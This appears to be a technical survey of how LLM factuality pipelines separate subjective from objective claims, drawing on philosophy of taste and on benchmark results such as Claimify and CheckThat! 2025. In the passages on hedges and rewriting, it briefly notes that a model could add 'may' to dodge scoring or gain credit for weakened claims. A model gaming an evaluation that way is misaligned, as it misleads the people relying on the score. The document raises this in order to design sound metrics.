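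Another response is that Olivia really means "I prefer Matisse" and Felicity really means "I prefer Picasso", so they don't contradict each other and the proof doesn't apply. Kölbel rejects this with an example about changing one's mind. Suppose someone believes on Monday that Matisse is better, looks at more paintings on Tuesday, and disagrees with that belief on Wednesday. They can now say that the belief "Matisse is better" was false, but that the belief "I prefer Matisse" was true when they held it. So the two sentences must express different beliefs.

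When a model rewrites claims during extraction, it can replace an opinion with a factual claim about the person who holds it. For example, it might change "Matisse is better than Picasso" to "The critic prefers Matisse to Picasso", which looks like a harmless clarification. The pipeline would then give the answer credit for a claim it did not make.

Kölbel's solution is to change step 4 so that a person makes a mistake by believing something that is not true from that person's own perspective. Perspectives can differ on questions of taste but not on the number of people in a room, so Olivia and Felicity can contradict each other about taste without either being wrong. Dugas (2018), in *Relativism, Faultlessness, and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, objects that this kind of faultlessness conflicts with people's intuitive understanding of the word.

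Lasersohn reached a similar account, mostly before learning of Kölbel's earlier work. He holds that "Roller coasters are fun" has the same content whoever says it, but is true or false only relative to a judge, usually the speaker. He argues against reading "fun" as fun for most members of some group, because a survey could then settle whether a roller coaster is fun. If Mary has just ridden one and disliked it, a survey will not convince her that it was fun. University rankings likewise cannot settle whether MIT is one of the best universities.

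A developer doesn't have to choose between these theories. Even a realist can admit there may be no way to settle the dispute about sardines, and a fact-checking pipeline can only use evidence. So the prompt could ask whether any evidence, including evidence nobody has found yet, could settle the disagreement, rather than whether people could reasonably disagree. For example, a chemical record or a lost letter might settle a question about Roman lead poisoning, but no discovery about sardines would settle whether they are tasty.

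### Independence from human judgment

The fourth question works well for the natural sciences. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, offers a rough test for what he calls observer-independent facts, which is whether they could have existed if there had been no conscious beings. Molecules, tectonic plates, and the gravity between the Earth and the Moon all pass.

A literal reading of the question would exclude much of what language models write about. A piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill only because people treat it as money. Marriages, elections and citizenship also depend on people recognizing them. Biographies are full of such facts. The literal reading would exclude "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in two sciences", because the prize is a human institution and a committee's judgment decides who gets it.

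Searle separates two meanings of "objective" and "subjective". In the ontological sense, the words describe how something exists. Pains and thoughts are ontologically subjective because they exist only when someone experiences them. In the epistemic sense, the words describe statements. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" is epistemically objective because its truth does not depend on observers' attitudes, while "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is a matter of opinion.

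The two senses can come apart, as these examples show:

| What the statement is about | Epistemically objective | Epistemically subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Something that exists without minds | Everest is 8,849 meters high. | Everest is majestic. |
| Something that depends on minds | Einstein believed that quantum mechanics was incomplete. | Einstein's beliefs about quantum mechanics were admirable. |

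A fact-checking filter needs the epistemic sense of "objective." Einstein's beliefs depended on his mind, but readers can find out what they were from his letters and papers, whatever their own views on physics. Similarly, when 60% of poll respondents disapprove of a president, each response is a judgment, but the percentage can be checked by counting the responses. Laws are also human creations, but someone who thinks British drivers must keep to the right is mistaken. Searle remarks that the social sciences would be impossible if we could have objective knowledge only of things independent of minds.

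"Everest is majestic" shows the opposite error. The mountain exists independently of human judgment, so a model that classifies the claim by the subject of the sentence might call it objective, even though whether Everest is majestic depends on human judgment.

The fix is to ask only about the judgment of the person assessing the claim, not about the minds of the people the claim describes.

### Is the distinction itself confused?

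Some philosophers would object to dividing statements into objective and subjective. *The Fact/Opinion Distinction* (Corvino, 2015) argues that people confidently sort statements into facts and opinions but can't explain how they do it. They usually call "There is beer in my refrigerator" a fact and "Wine tastes better than beer" an opinion. They also call "The earth was created by an omnipotent God" an opinion, even though whether God created it doesn't depend on what anyone believes or prefers.

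Corvino thinks the everyday distinction mixes up at least three others:

- belief and reality, meaning what people think about the world and how it is
- subjective and objective, meaning what depends on minds and what does not
- normative and descriptive, meaning statements that evaluate the world and statements that represent it

Each cue separates objective from subjective statements differently. The claim that God exists is descriptive and concerns an objective matter, but people classify it as an opinion because it is hard to prove. "Genocide is wrong" is normative, but many people think it would be true even if nobody believed it, which would make it objective. Proof is not a neutral standard either, because people may disagree about whether an argument for God's existence is convincing.

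This criticism applies to Bouchard and colleagues' prompt. Its question about evaluative terms tests for normative language, its question about human judgment tests for dependence on minds, and the other two concern proof and controversy. The prompt therefore asks the model about several properties at once, so it's not surprising that the answers sometimes conflict.

Corvino suggests revised definitions before rejecting the distinction between fact and opinion altogether. A statement of fact would have objective content and good support from the available evidence. A statement of opinion would have subjective content or lack good support. These definitions may help in a classroom or a debate, but they would make a factuality score useless. The filter would remove "Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes" as an opinion because the claim lacks good support. Model A in the earlier example had 16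 objective claims, of which the evidence supported 12. Only those 12 would remain under Corvino's definitions, and the model's precision would rise from 0.75 to 1. Any other model would also score 1 if the filter caught all its unsupported claims.

Prompts should therefore avoid the words "fact" and "opinion" where possible. "Objective" and "subjective" are also ambiguous, but a prompt can define them by whether evidence could settle the claim.

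*Facts vs. Opinions* (2022) recommends that teachers drop the fact/opinion distinction instead of sharpening it. Students who regard moral claims as "just opinions" often assume there is no point in arguing about them. Corvino has the same worry, because "That's just your opinion" tends to end a conversation. This is a fair objection to using the label to dismiss a claim. But removing "Genocide is wrong" before fact-checking implies only that searching for evidence is the wrong way to assess the statement, and a philosopher can still give good reasons for it.

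Hutchins and Kelley (2023), in *Fact and Opinion*, defend a more moderate position. They agree that no single criterion separates factual statements from opinions, but they think the distinction has several dimensions, as terms for natural kinds (categories that exist in nature, such as biological species) do. This would justify using several cues. A developer still needs a rule for when the cues conflict, since the classifier has to return one label.

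### When the cues conflict

The simplest rule is to remove a claim if any cue suggests that it is subjective. The table at the end of this section lists 11 difficult claims, six of which are objective, and this rule would remove five of those six. A majority vote among the cues does better, labeling seven of the 11 claims correctly and tying on the other four. The claims were chosen for their difficulty rather than sampled from real model output, so these counts don't measure how often either rule would fail in practice. They do show that adding up the cues can't replace deciding what the filter is for.

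A better rule is to use the cues to notice possible opinions, and then ask whether all possible evidence, including mathematical proof, would settle the claim for two people who agreed on what its words meant. If it would, the claim is objective. Whether anyone can obtain that evidence is a question of verifiability, which the pipeline should label separately.

#### Vague words

Vagueness complicates this test. Two people could know exactly how much coffee Italians drink and still disagree about whether it is "a lot". They might also disagree about whether "Marie Curie's work was important for medicine", even if they knew the full history of medicine. A filter that removes one of these claims but keeps the other may seem inconsistent.

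"A lot of coffee" refers to a single scale, the amount people drink. "A lot" has no exact threshold, but the verifier can compare countries and reach the same verdict on any ordinary threshold. "Important" could refer to several scales. One person might count the patients who received radium treatment, and another might give more weight to the research that followed. Choosing between them is a judgment about what matters in medicine. Similarly, "the worst earthquake" could refer to deaths, damage or magnitude.

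A vague claim can stay if it implies one scale, but it should name its scale if several are possible. "Doctors used radium to treat tumors" states a specific contribution, so it doesn't need filtering. However, the filter removes some claims most readers would accept, such as the one about Curie. A team can keep such claims if it tells the grader what would count as support and applies the same rule to every model.

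#### Predictions and hedges

Predictions often look like opinions because nobody can prove them yet. Corvino's examples include "A Democrat will win the presidency in 2016", which people called an opinion before that election. The claim was objective all along because its truth did not depend on the taste of whoever assessed it, but nobody could verify it until the votes were counted in November 2016, when it turned out to be false. The filter should label predictions separately and leave them out of the score until the outcome is known.

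Probability makes this harder. Kölbel describes two people who disagree about whether Brazil will "probably" win the World Cup. If they started with different estimates and updated them correctly, some theories of probability imply that neither has made a mistake. Stephenson, in *A Parallel Account of Epistemic Modals and Predicates of Personal Taste*, extends Lasersohn's theory to "might" and "must", where truth depends on what the judge knows instead of the judge's taste. "The Iliad might have had several authors" could be true relative to what one scholar knows and false relative to what another knows.

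It makes more sense to classify a hedged claim without its hedge, then put the hedge back before verification. A strict reader of these theories might remove all hedged claims as subjective, but a model could then add "may" to its doubtful claims to avoid having them scored. For example, the claim that the Iliad may have had several authors stays, because whether it did is a question about the past. The verifier should then judge whether the evidence leaves this open as a real possibility, because the claim was hedged.

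#### Eleven hard cases

In the table, O means a cue suggests an objective statement, S means it suggests a subjective one, and a question mark means the result depends on how the classifier reads the question.

| Claim | Data | Terms | Disagreement | Independence | Where the cues conflict | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported opinion: "The reviewer called the film beautiful." | O | S | O | ? | The wording is evaluative, but the review is on record. | Objective. The claim is about what the reviewer wrote, and the film's beauty doesn't affect it. |
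| Superlative: "The Tangshan earthquake was the worst of the 20th century." | ? | S | S | ? | Data exist for several meanings of "worst". | Subjective as worded. It becomes objective if it names a scale, such as deaths. |
| Causal claim: "Lead poisoning contributed to the fall of Rome." | O | O | S | O | Experts disagree about a past event. | Objective. More evidence could settle the dispute. |
| Prediction: "Brazil will win the next World Cup." | S | O | S | O | No data exist yet, but the result won't depend on the assessor. | Objective but not yet verifiable. Leave it out of the score under a separate label. |
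| Moral claim: "Genocide is wrong." | S | S | O | ? | Nearly everyone agrees with an evaluation. | Subjective for scoring purposes. Evidence about events cannot settle it without a moral premise. |
| Importance: "Marie Curie's work was important for medicine." | ? | S | O | ? | Few people would dispute it, but "important" has several scales. | Subjective as worded. Check any specific contribution that the answer mentions. |
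| Diagnosis: "Van Gogh had bipolar disorder." | O | O | S | ? | Doctors disagree, and the symptoms are partly mental. | Objective. Mental states are real, and published criteria define the disorder. |
| Ranking: "MIT is one of the best universities in the world." | O | S | O | S | Rankings supply data for an evaluation. | Subjective as worded. It becomes objective if it reports a named ranking and year. |
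| Hedge: "The Iliad may have had several authors." | O | O | S | ? | "May" depends on what someone knows. | Objective. Classify the claim without the hedge, then verify it with the hedge. |
| Generalization: "Italians drink a lot of coffee." | O | O | ? | O | People may set different thresholds for "a lot". | Objective. The claim implies one scale, and statistics can place Italy on it. |
| Thick term: "The king was cruel to prisoners." | ? | S | O | ? | One word both describes and condemns. | Subjective as worded. Check separate claims about what the king did. |

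## What pipelines remove, and at which step

Developers have filtered out subjective statements at four steps: on whole sentences before decomposition, in the instructions for extracting claims, on the extracted claims, and at verification, where the grader can return an extra verdict such as "subjective". The choice of step matters most for statements that mix fact and opinion, because at some steps the pipeline can separate the checkable part from the evaluative part, while at others it must keep or drop both.

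### How decomposition turns praise into claims

Many opinions become separate claims only when a model splits the text. Bouchard and colleagues print a decomposition prompt in which one example splits two sentences about Emory University into five fact pieces. The sentences praise the university's athletics, name its league and give its mascot, and the first fact piece is "Emory University has a strong athletics program".

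Both original sentences contain something to check, so neither is pure opinion, but one in five of the claims drawn from them is. A model that learns from this example will list every passing compliment as a separate claim, which counts as much in the score as a date or a place. The prompt tells the model to write "NONE" for a sentence without any independent fact, but this doesn't exclude a compliment that shares its sentence with a fact.

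### Filtering whole sentences

Filtering takes the least compute when it is done on sentences. In the study by Bouchard and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick's biographies averaged 5.4 sentences and 21.65 claims, so a sentence filter would make about a quarter as many decisions as a claim filter. The pipeline also avoids splitting the dropped sentences into claims.

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) could filter out sentences with no factual statement from 94 ChatGPT answers. Ten annotators, working in pairs, found a factual statement in 277 of the 311 sentences. ChatGPT classified 81.4% of the sentences correctly, while a filter that kept every sentence would have been right for 89.1%.

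Most of ChatGPT's errors were false exclusions. It rejected 46 sentences that contained factual statements, and the published accuracy implies that it correctly rejected only about 22. About two thirds of the sentences this filter discarded would therefore have contained something to check.

Accuracy favors keeping every sentence, because missing the rare class barely lowers the score. On macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, ChatGPT scores 0.66 and keeping everything scores 0.47. GPT-3.5-turbo is also long out of date, but the class imbalance will affect newer models too. If nine in ten sentences contain facts, a small error rate on those sentences can cause more wrong removals than right ones.

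A second weakness of yes-or-no labels, which a better model can't fix, is that one sentence can contain both fact and opinion. "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of strong leadership" states John's job and praises his leadership. If the filter keeps the sentence, the praise goes on to decomposition, and if it drops the sentence, the job title isn't scored, whether or not it is correct.

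### Rewriting sentences before extraction

The sentence about John comes from the annotation guidelines in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025). The paper's system, Claimify, rewrites such sentences. In its first stage, Selection, a language model reads a sentence together with the question and some of the surrounding text. The model can discard the sentence if nothing in it is verifiable, return it unchanged, or rewrite it to keep only the verifiable content.

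One input sentence described how an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. The selection step removed "mind blowing" and kept the rest. It also cut a closing remark about the creativity of Islamic civilization from a sentence about Islamic calligraphy, but kept the statement that styles developed over time and across regions.

Claimify's second stage checks for ambiguity, including doubt about whose opinion a sentence expresses. Suppose an answer includes the statement that John emphasized the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The point about mentorship could be John's, which a fact-checker can look up, or it could be the writer's interpretation. If the context doesn't show which, Claimify drops the whole sentence, even if other parts are clear. This happened to 3.2% of sentences when Claimify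 ran on GPT-4o and 5.4% on a Mistral model. A third stage splits the remaining sentences into claims.

#### How accurate Claimify is

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators judged whether each of the 6,490 sentences contained a verifiable factual claim, and 63% did. To examine how Claimify handled sentences that mix verifiable and unverifiable content, the researchers also had a model split each sentence into single pieces of information, called elements, and label each one verifiable or unverifiable. They counted an unverifiable element as wrongly included only if an extracted claim stated it explicitly.

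The table compares Claimify with four other systems, all running on GPT-4o. Factcheck-GPT is the pipeline from Wang and colleagues' project. Like AFaCTA, it only classifies sentences, so neither has results for elements.

| System | Accuracy on sentences | Sentences with a factual claim: kept | Sentences without one: removed | Verifiable elements: kept | Unverifiable elements: left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
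| Claimify | 91.8% | 93.9% | 88.3% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| AFaCTA | 81.6% | 94.5% | 59.8% | – | – |
| Factcheck-GPT | 81.5% | 96.1% | 56.5% | – | – |
| VeriScore | 79.0% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 65.0% | 99.5% | 6.5% | 87.4% | 26.2% |

Claimify's accuracy on elements was 87.9%, and it is the only system in the table that does well at both keeping factual content and removing the rest. AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT keep nearly all the factual sentences but also about 40% of the others. SAFE extracts at least one claim from almost every sentence, factual or not. Claimify still loses some facts, since about a third of the elements counted as left out were verifiable.

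A further experiment measured how much rewriting sentences helps. The complete system reached a macro-F1 of 83.7 on elements. The score fell to 74.7 when Selection could only keep or drop sentences, and to 54.4 without Selection. Keeping or dropping sentences therefore accounts for about 20 points of the improvement, and rewriting them accounts for another nine.

These figures measure how well Claimify finds verifiable content, which is a broader task than removing opinions. The annotation guidelines also exclude speculation, advice, broad generalizations and sentences that only introduce a list. In one case, Selection cut a warning that some organisms may not survive much longer without conservation. That is a prediction, and a filter for subjective statements alone should have kept it. A team that uses Claimify therefore can't report everything Claimify removes as "subjective".

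Claimify's developers also had a large part in setting the standard it was judged against. One of them was among the three annotators and had the final say on disagreements in the main round. For elements, they used only the 81% of sentences where the model's labels matched the human ones, which probably left out some harder cases. They did review a random sample of 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels. Claimify was also the most accurate system with each of the other two models they tried, so its lead is probably real, but the size of that lead on other kinds of text is uncertain.

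### Filtering during extraction

VeriScore's model leaves opinions out as it writes the claims, which needs no extra call.

The study in which annotators preferred VeriScore's lists to SAFE's gave no error rates for individual claims. In Metropolitansky and Larson's results, VeriScore lets through only 3% of unverifiable elements but misses 44% of verifiable ones, and it extracts nothing from about a third of the sentences that contain a factual claim. This is consistent with the annotators' preference, since a list can include few unverifiable claims and still omit many verifiable ones.

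These omissions should not all be attributed to the placement. VeriScore uses one prompt to select, split and clarify claims, while Claimify divides the work among three stages. VeriScore also requires each claim to describe a single event or state, a narrower target than the annotators used. A different extraction prompt might omit much less.

Extraction has a more lasting drawback, which is that it leaves no record of what the model omitted. A developer sees only the extracted claims and has to reread the answer to find the missing ones. No one can report what share of the claims the filter removed, because the removed statements never became claims. Asking the model to list each omitted passage with a reason would help, although it may overlook passages in that list too.

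### Filtering finished claims

After decomposition, a filter can classify the subjective and objective parts of a mixed sentence separately. It also produces a list of removed claims that a person can read.

#### SAFE's relevance check

SAFE's filter at this stage is meant to remove claims that are irrelevant to the user's question, such as a remark about the Nile in an answer about the Eiffel Tower. But in the test by Song and colleagues, more than half of the claims it removed were relevant.

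One of the lost claims concerned Castello Maniace, a castle in Sicily. The question asked how the most beautifully decorated castles had looked inside and whether any were especially beautiful. The check removed the claim that builders worked on the castle from 1232 to 1239, even though anyone can look up those dates. The same answer calls the castle particularly beautiful, and a relevance check would have no reason to remove that opinion, because it responds directly to the question. Relevance and objectivity are separate properties, so a pipeline that needs to filter for both should use two labels.

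An extra pass over every claim also takes time. Song and colleagues report that it took 35 minutes to run 100 claims, one after another, through a GPT-4 pipeline that rewrites each claim and then checks its relevance. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of calls.

#### Factcheck-Bench's four labels

Wang and colleagues sort claims into factual claims, opinions, "not a claim" (questions, exclamations and commands) and "other", which covers remarks such as a model's statement that it cannot do something. Their annotators labeled 661 of 678 claims as factual, 16 as opinions and one as "not a claim".

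ChatGPT labeled 93.2% of the claims correctly, compared with 97.5% for a filter that labeled every claim factual. Its macro-F1 was also slightly lower, at 0.319 against 0.329. It labeled more of the actual opinions "factual claim" than "opinion", so it would have been little use as an opinion filter. However, sixteen opinions are too few for a precise error rate, and Wang and colleagues had looked for answers that consist mostly of facts and contain errors.

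In their design, removed claims skip verification, but the last step merges these opinions with the true and corrected claims to write a corrected answer. This is sensible for a tool that edits answers, since readers may want the advice and judgments even if nobody can verify them.

#### The study by Bouchard and colleagues

Bouchard and colleagues filter out subjective claims but don't filter sentences, because a sentence typically contains several claims that differ in objectivity. Their sentence-level results therefore include all the opinions, and a single error makes even a long sentence count as wrong. For both reasons, the two levels are not directly comparable. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on biographies, for example, was 0.686 for claims and 0.411 for sentences.

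The classifier receives one claim at a time, without the original question or the sentence the claim came from. This hardly matters for a self-contained claim such as "Mount Everest is 8,849 meters high". But Metropolitansky and Larson point to list items such as "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could describe what a company has done or recommend what it should do. Only the line that introduces the list makes clear which is meant. The fix is to include the question and the surrounding text in the classification prompt.

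The researchers validated two other parts of the pipeline. The hand check of 410 claims tested decomposition, so a compliment copied accurately from the answer would pass. The researchers also had GPT-4o regrade samples that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. The samples contained 400 items at each level for each of four models. On claims, the two graders agreed 89% to 92% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.78 to 0.84. On sentences, kappa ranged from 0.63 to 0.70, probably because a sentence can be partly right.

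Those are good results for decomposition and grading, but they don't show whether the filter removed the right claims. The paper reports no human check of the objectivity label.

It also doesn't state how many claims the filter removed. The table shows the calculation behind the 26% and 3% estimates for Llama 4 Maverick.

| | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500 | 400 |
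| Average claims per answer | 21.65 | 25.37 |
| Claims before filtering (calculated) | 10,825 | 10,148 |
| Objective claims analyzed | 7,972 | 9,842 |
| Difference | 2,853 (26%) | 306 (3%) |

The filter may not explain the whole difference, since a pipeline can also lose claims when a model returns an unreadable label or a later step fails. Missing answers are an unlikely explanation, because the same calculation for sentences gives 2,700 for the biographies and 2,228 for the other questions, close to the 2,701 and 2,226 included in the analysis.

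If the classifier labeled most of the missing 26% of claims subjective, it found opinions in these biographies about ten times as often as Wang and colleagues' annotators did in their sample, where 2.4% of claims were opinions. The texts differ, and model-written biographies tend to call people influential or their work significant. But the classifier's prompt also lists "significant" and "important" as warning words, so false exclusions could account for part of the gap. Checking this would require reading a sample of the removed claims.

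### An extra verdict at verification

A pipeline can also filter out subjective claims during grading, when the grader has the evidence. In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the Wikipedia article and had it label each claim True, False or Subjective in a single step.

This avoids a separate classification step, and the grader can use the article to understand an unclear claim. However, the definition of "Subjective" includes any claim that the grader cannot verify from the article, as well as opinions.

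Suppose a model invents a regional chess title for a chemist. The Wikipedia article never mentions chess, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. Under this definition, the claim is labeled "Subjective" and excluded from the evaluation, even though it is objective and false. A model would therefore lose credit for getting a birth date wrong but not for inventing something too obscure for the article to contradict.

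Jiang, Ruan and colleagues don't report how many claims they removed, but Song and colleagues' verification study suggests how much removing claims could change precision. Precision in that study is 176/320, or 55%, if the 135 inconclusive claims count as unsupported. If a grader called all 135 subjective and removed them, precision would be 176/185, or 95%.

Neither number is the true accuracy. Song and colleagues investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims. The full text of a web page confirmed one, and two were too vague to check. For the other 12, more searching turned up only one weak contradiction. Bouchard and colleagues take the opposite approach from Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, telling their grader to answer "No" whenever the article lacks the information. That catches the invented chess title but also penalizes a true detail that Wikipedia omits.

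Jiang, Ruan and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding subjects with Wikipedia articles under 1,500 characters, since longer articles cover more of what a model might mention. They chose GPT-4-Turbo for its low error rate but do not report the rate. Dropping doubtful claims was reasonable for their purpose, which was to test whether confidence measures can distinguish true claims from false ones. A team that wants a factuality score needs a fourth label in addition to their three, such as "not found in the source", so that it can count the doubtful claims as unsupported or report them separately.

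### One sentence through all four placements

The sentence "Emory University has a strong athletics program and competes in Division I of the NCAA," adapted from the decomposition prompt, contains an opinion and an error. Emory competes in Division III of the NCAA, the body that organizes most American college sports.

If the rest of the answer has ten objective claims and the evidence supports eight of them, the correct precision is 8/11 = 0.73, because the false claim about the division should count and the compliment should not.

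| Placement | What happens to the sentence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter that drops mixed sentences | The error disappears along with the compliment. | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Sentence filter that keeps mixed sentences | Both parts become claims. The grader rejects the error and may accept or reject the compliment. | 9/12 = 0.75 or 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Sentence filter that rewrites, as in Claimify | Selection cuts the compliment, and extraction returns the claim about the division. | 8/11 = 0.73 |
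| During extraction | The model writes down only the claim about the division. | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| After decomposition | The classifier removes the compliment and keeps the claim about the division. | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| At verification, with Jiang, Ruan and colleagues' labels | The compliment is "Subjective" and the division "False", if the article gives the correct division. | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| The same, but the article doesn't mention the division | The grader calls both claims "Subjective". | 8/10 = 0.80 |

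Subjective statements can be removed correctly at several steps if the model makes no mistakes, so the choice of step depends on which mistakes are likely and how easily a developer can find them. If the classifier wrongly removes the claim about the division after decomposition, the claim appears in the list of removals, where a reviewer can spot it. If the extraction model omits the claim, it leaves reviewers no record of it. Removal at verification also produces a list, but the grader's decision may depend on the article, and an article that praises Emory's teams could lead the grader to label the compliment "True".

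None of these studies compares the placements with the same model and the same definition of "subjective". For a score that other people will rely on, filtering after decomposition is still the best default, because it separates most mixed sentences and leaves a record. The classifier should receive the original sentence and the question along with the claim. A team with a large volume of text could save money at little risk by adding a sentence filter before decomposition that drops only greetings, questions and refusals. Claimify's rewriting is a good alternative if the team stores each sentence before and after the change, so reviewers can see what Selection cut.

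### When the parts don't separate

Decomposition doesn't always separate the subjective and objective parts of a statement. From "Emory's strong athletics program competes in Division I", a model could reasonably produce a single claim that still contains "strong". Like a sentence filter, the claim filter must then either keep "strong" or remove the whole claim, including the error about Division I.

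The simplest remedy is to delete the evaluative word if the remaining claim is still something the answer asserted. Deleting "strong" leaves the claim about Division I intact. The rule also covers the neutron star's "mind blowing speeds". It doesn't work for "Marie Curie's work was important for medicine" or "The king was cruel to prisoners", because nothing checkable remains without the evaluation. These claims should go to the classifier unchanged.

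When an answer attributes an opinion to someone, the rewriting step must keep the attribution. If an answer says that a reviewer called a film beautiful, deleting "the reviewer called" would turn a report that anyone can check into an opinion that the next step removes.

Rewriting can also weaken a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines include a description of John Smith as "instrumental in numerous renewable energy initiatives", and give its verifiable content as Smith "is involved in renewable energy initiatives", which is much easier to confirm. If Smith attended one meeting, the evidence might support the rewritten claim, and the model would get credit for an exaggeration. The rewriting prompt should therefore allow deletions but forbid replacing a strong word with a milder one. If a deletion would leave no claim from the answer, the pipeline should pass the original wording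 to the classifier.

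## Prompting a language model to classify statements

The classifier that removes subjective claims is usually a general-purpose language model given written instructions. A developer can change these instructions in minutes. In one test, the model rejected about a tenth of the objective sentences with one wording and nearly half with another. Most of the evidence on how to write the instructions comes from news articles and political speeches, because annotators have labeled thousands of sentences from both.

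### The CheckThat! 2025 task

CheckThat! is a yearly competition on automated fact-checking in which every team gets the same data. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity in News* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which systems had to decide whether a sentence from a news article expressed its author's viewpoint or was objective. The data contained about 14,000 sentences in nine languages. Teams received training data in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, German and Italian. The organizers tested the systems on Arabic, English, German and Italian, on a multilingual mix, and on Greek, Polish, Romanian and Ukrainian, which had no training data.

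The score was macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight. The English test set had 215 objective and 85 subjective sentences, so a system that labeled every sentence objective would score 0.42. The organizers' baseline was a simple classifier trained on numerical representations of the sentences.

Most teams fine-tuned encoders, which are small language models, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that represent a text as numbers instead of writing a reply. Fine-tuning means training a model further on labeled examples.

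| Track | Winning team | Method | Macro-F1 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | SmolLab_SEU | Fine-tuned encoders | 0.852 | 0.696 |
| Romanian | QU-NLP | Fine-tuned encoder with added word statistics | 0.813 | 0.646 |
| Italian | XplaiNLP | Prompted o3-mini | 0.810 | 0.694 |
| English | QU-NLP | Fine-tuned encoder with added features | 0.805 | 0.537 |
| Multilingual | TIFIN INDIA | Several fine-tuned encoders | 0.755 | 0.639 |
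| Polish | CEA-LIST | Prompted models and a fine-tuned encoder | 0.692 | 0.572 |
| Arabic | CEA-LIST | Prompted models and a fine-tuned encoder | 0.688 | 0.513 |
| Ukrainian | CSECU-Learners | Fine-tuned encoders | 0.642 | 0.630 |
| Greek | AI Wizards | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.507 | 0.416 |

Fine-tuned encoders won six of the nine tracks, and a prompt alone won one, Italian. In English, CEA-LIST's mixture came third with 0.774 and XplaiNLP's prompt came tenth with 0.723. Few teams relied on prompts, so the number of wins partly reflects which methods teams chose to enter. The gaps are also small, since three points on a test of 300 sentences correspond to roughly ten sentences.

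Prompting had done much worse a year earlier. In *CLaC-2 at CheckThat! 2024*, Gruman and Kosseim (2024) used a one-line prompt to ask Google's Gemini whether a sentence was objective or subjective. They added 600 labeled sentences to the prompt and took the majority vote of Gemini's answers for the original sentence and two paraphrases, but their score of 0.450 was below that year's baseline of 0.635.

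The 2026 edition has no subjectivity task. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a return to the core of fact-checking, with tasks on finding the studies behind social media posts, checking numerical claims and writing fact-checking articles. The series' latest subjectivity results are therefore from 2025, and they come from models such as GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini that are now well behind the best. Current models may score higher, but annotators agreed only moderately on the English test sentences (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement), so even a very good model would often differ from the official labels.

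### Criteria and worked examples

The simplest prompt in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* told GPT-4o-mini that it was a linguistic expert and should answer "OBJ" or "SUBJ", without defining either label.

The team's extended prompt added criteria from the annotation guidelines. Factual information counts as objective even if it is debatable. Direct quotations also count as objective, because the task concerns the article's author, not the person quoted. Statements of the author's own feelings are objective if nobody could fact-check them or put them more neutrally. Opinions, interpretations and evaluations are subjective. Intensifiers, such as "so" in "so damaged", and speculation, including predictions, are signs of subjectivity.

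A third version added labeled sentences from the training data, half of them subjective.

The team published macro-F1 and the precision and recall for the subjective class. These figures are consistent with an English development set of 362 objective and 122 subjective sentences, so we can estimate how many sentences of each kind the systems got wrong. In a claim filter, the errors in the third column below would be false exclusions, and those in the fourth would be false inclusions.

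| Setup | Macro-F1 | Objective called subjective (of 362) | Subjective called objective (of 122) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.54 | 174 | 40 |
| Written criteria | 0.66 | 80 | 54 |
| Criteria and 6 examples | 0.76 | 33 | 49 |
| Criteria and 12 examples | 0.76 | 40 | 45 |
| Debate between two models | 0.77 | 54 | 34 |
| Vote of five models | 0.79 | 22 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.70 | 15 | 74 |

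When the prompt contained only the question, the model wrongly excluded almost half of the objective sentences. Adding criteria reduced this to 22%, and adding six examples reduced it to 9%. Both of these prompts missed more subjective sentences than the question alone did, so they improved on it only by wrongly excluding fewer objective sentences.

Prompting with six examples and using the debate give nearly the same macro-F1, but their errors differ in ways that matter for a filter. The debate wrongly rejected about 21 more objective sentences and missed 15 fewer subjective ones. Prompting with six examples is the better choice for a team that mainly worries about deleting facts, and it needs only one call per sentence.

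Selecting the prompt's examples by similarity gained little over choosing them at random, so a varied set seems sufficient. GPT-4o-mini reached a macro-F1 of 0.76 with random examples, 0.75 with the training sentences least similar to the one being classified, and 0.70 with the most similar. With Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, the least similar examples did best by about two points.

Meyer and Roth (2025), in *nlu@utn at CheckThat! 2025*, tested criteria and examples separately. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite four prompts based on the guidelines for the English corpus and measured macro-F1 on a different development set:

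- a bare question: 0.66
- a short definition with labeled examples: 0.73
- detailed criteria without examples: 0.75
- the full guidelines, with both: 0.78

Adding criteria or examples to the prompt helped, and adding both worked best. However, a prompt with the full guidelines scored 0.72 on the official test set and 0.65 on the development set that CEA-LIST appears to have used. If one prompt's score can vary this much between samples from the same kind of source, a difference of two or three points between prompts on a single sample is weak evidence that one is better.

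The 0.65 is also close to CEA-LIST's score with its criteria, which was 0.66 before the team added training sentences and 0.76 after. The guidelines' own examples illustrate special cases such as nicknames and proverbs, while randomly drawn sentences are more typical of what the model has to classify. This could explain the gap between 0.65 and 0.76, although the two teams also used different models.

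#### When more detail hurts

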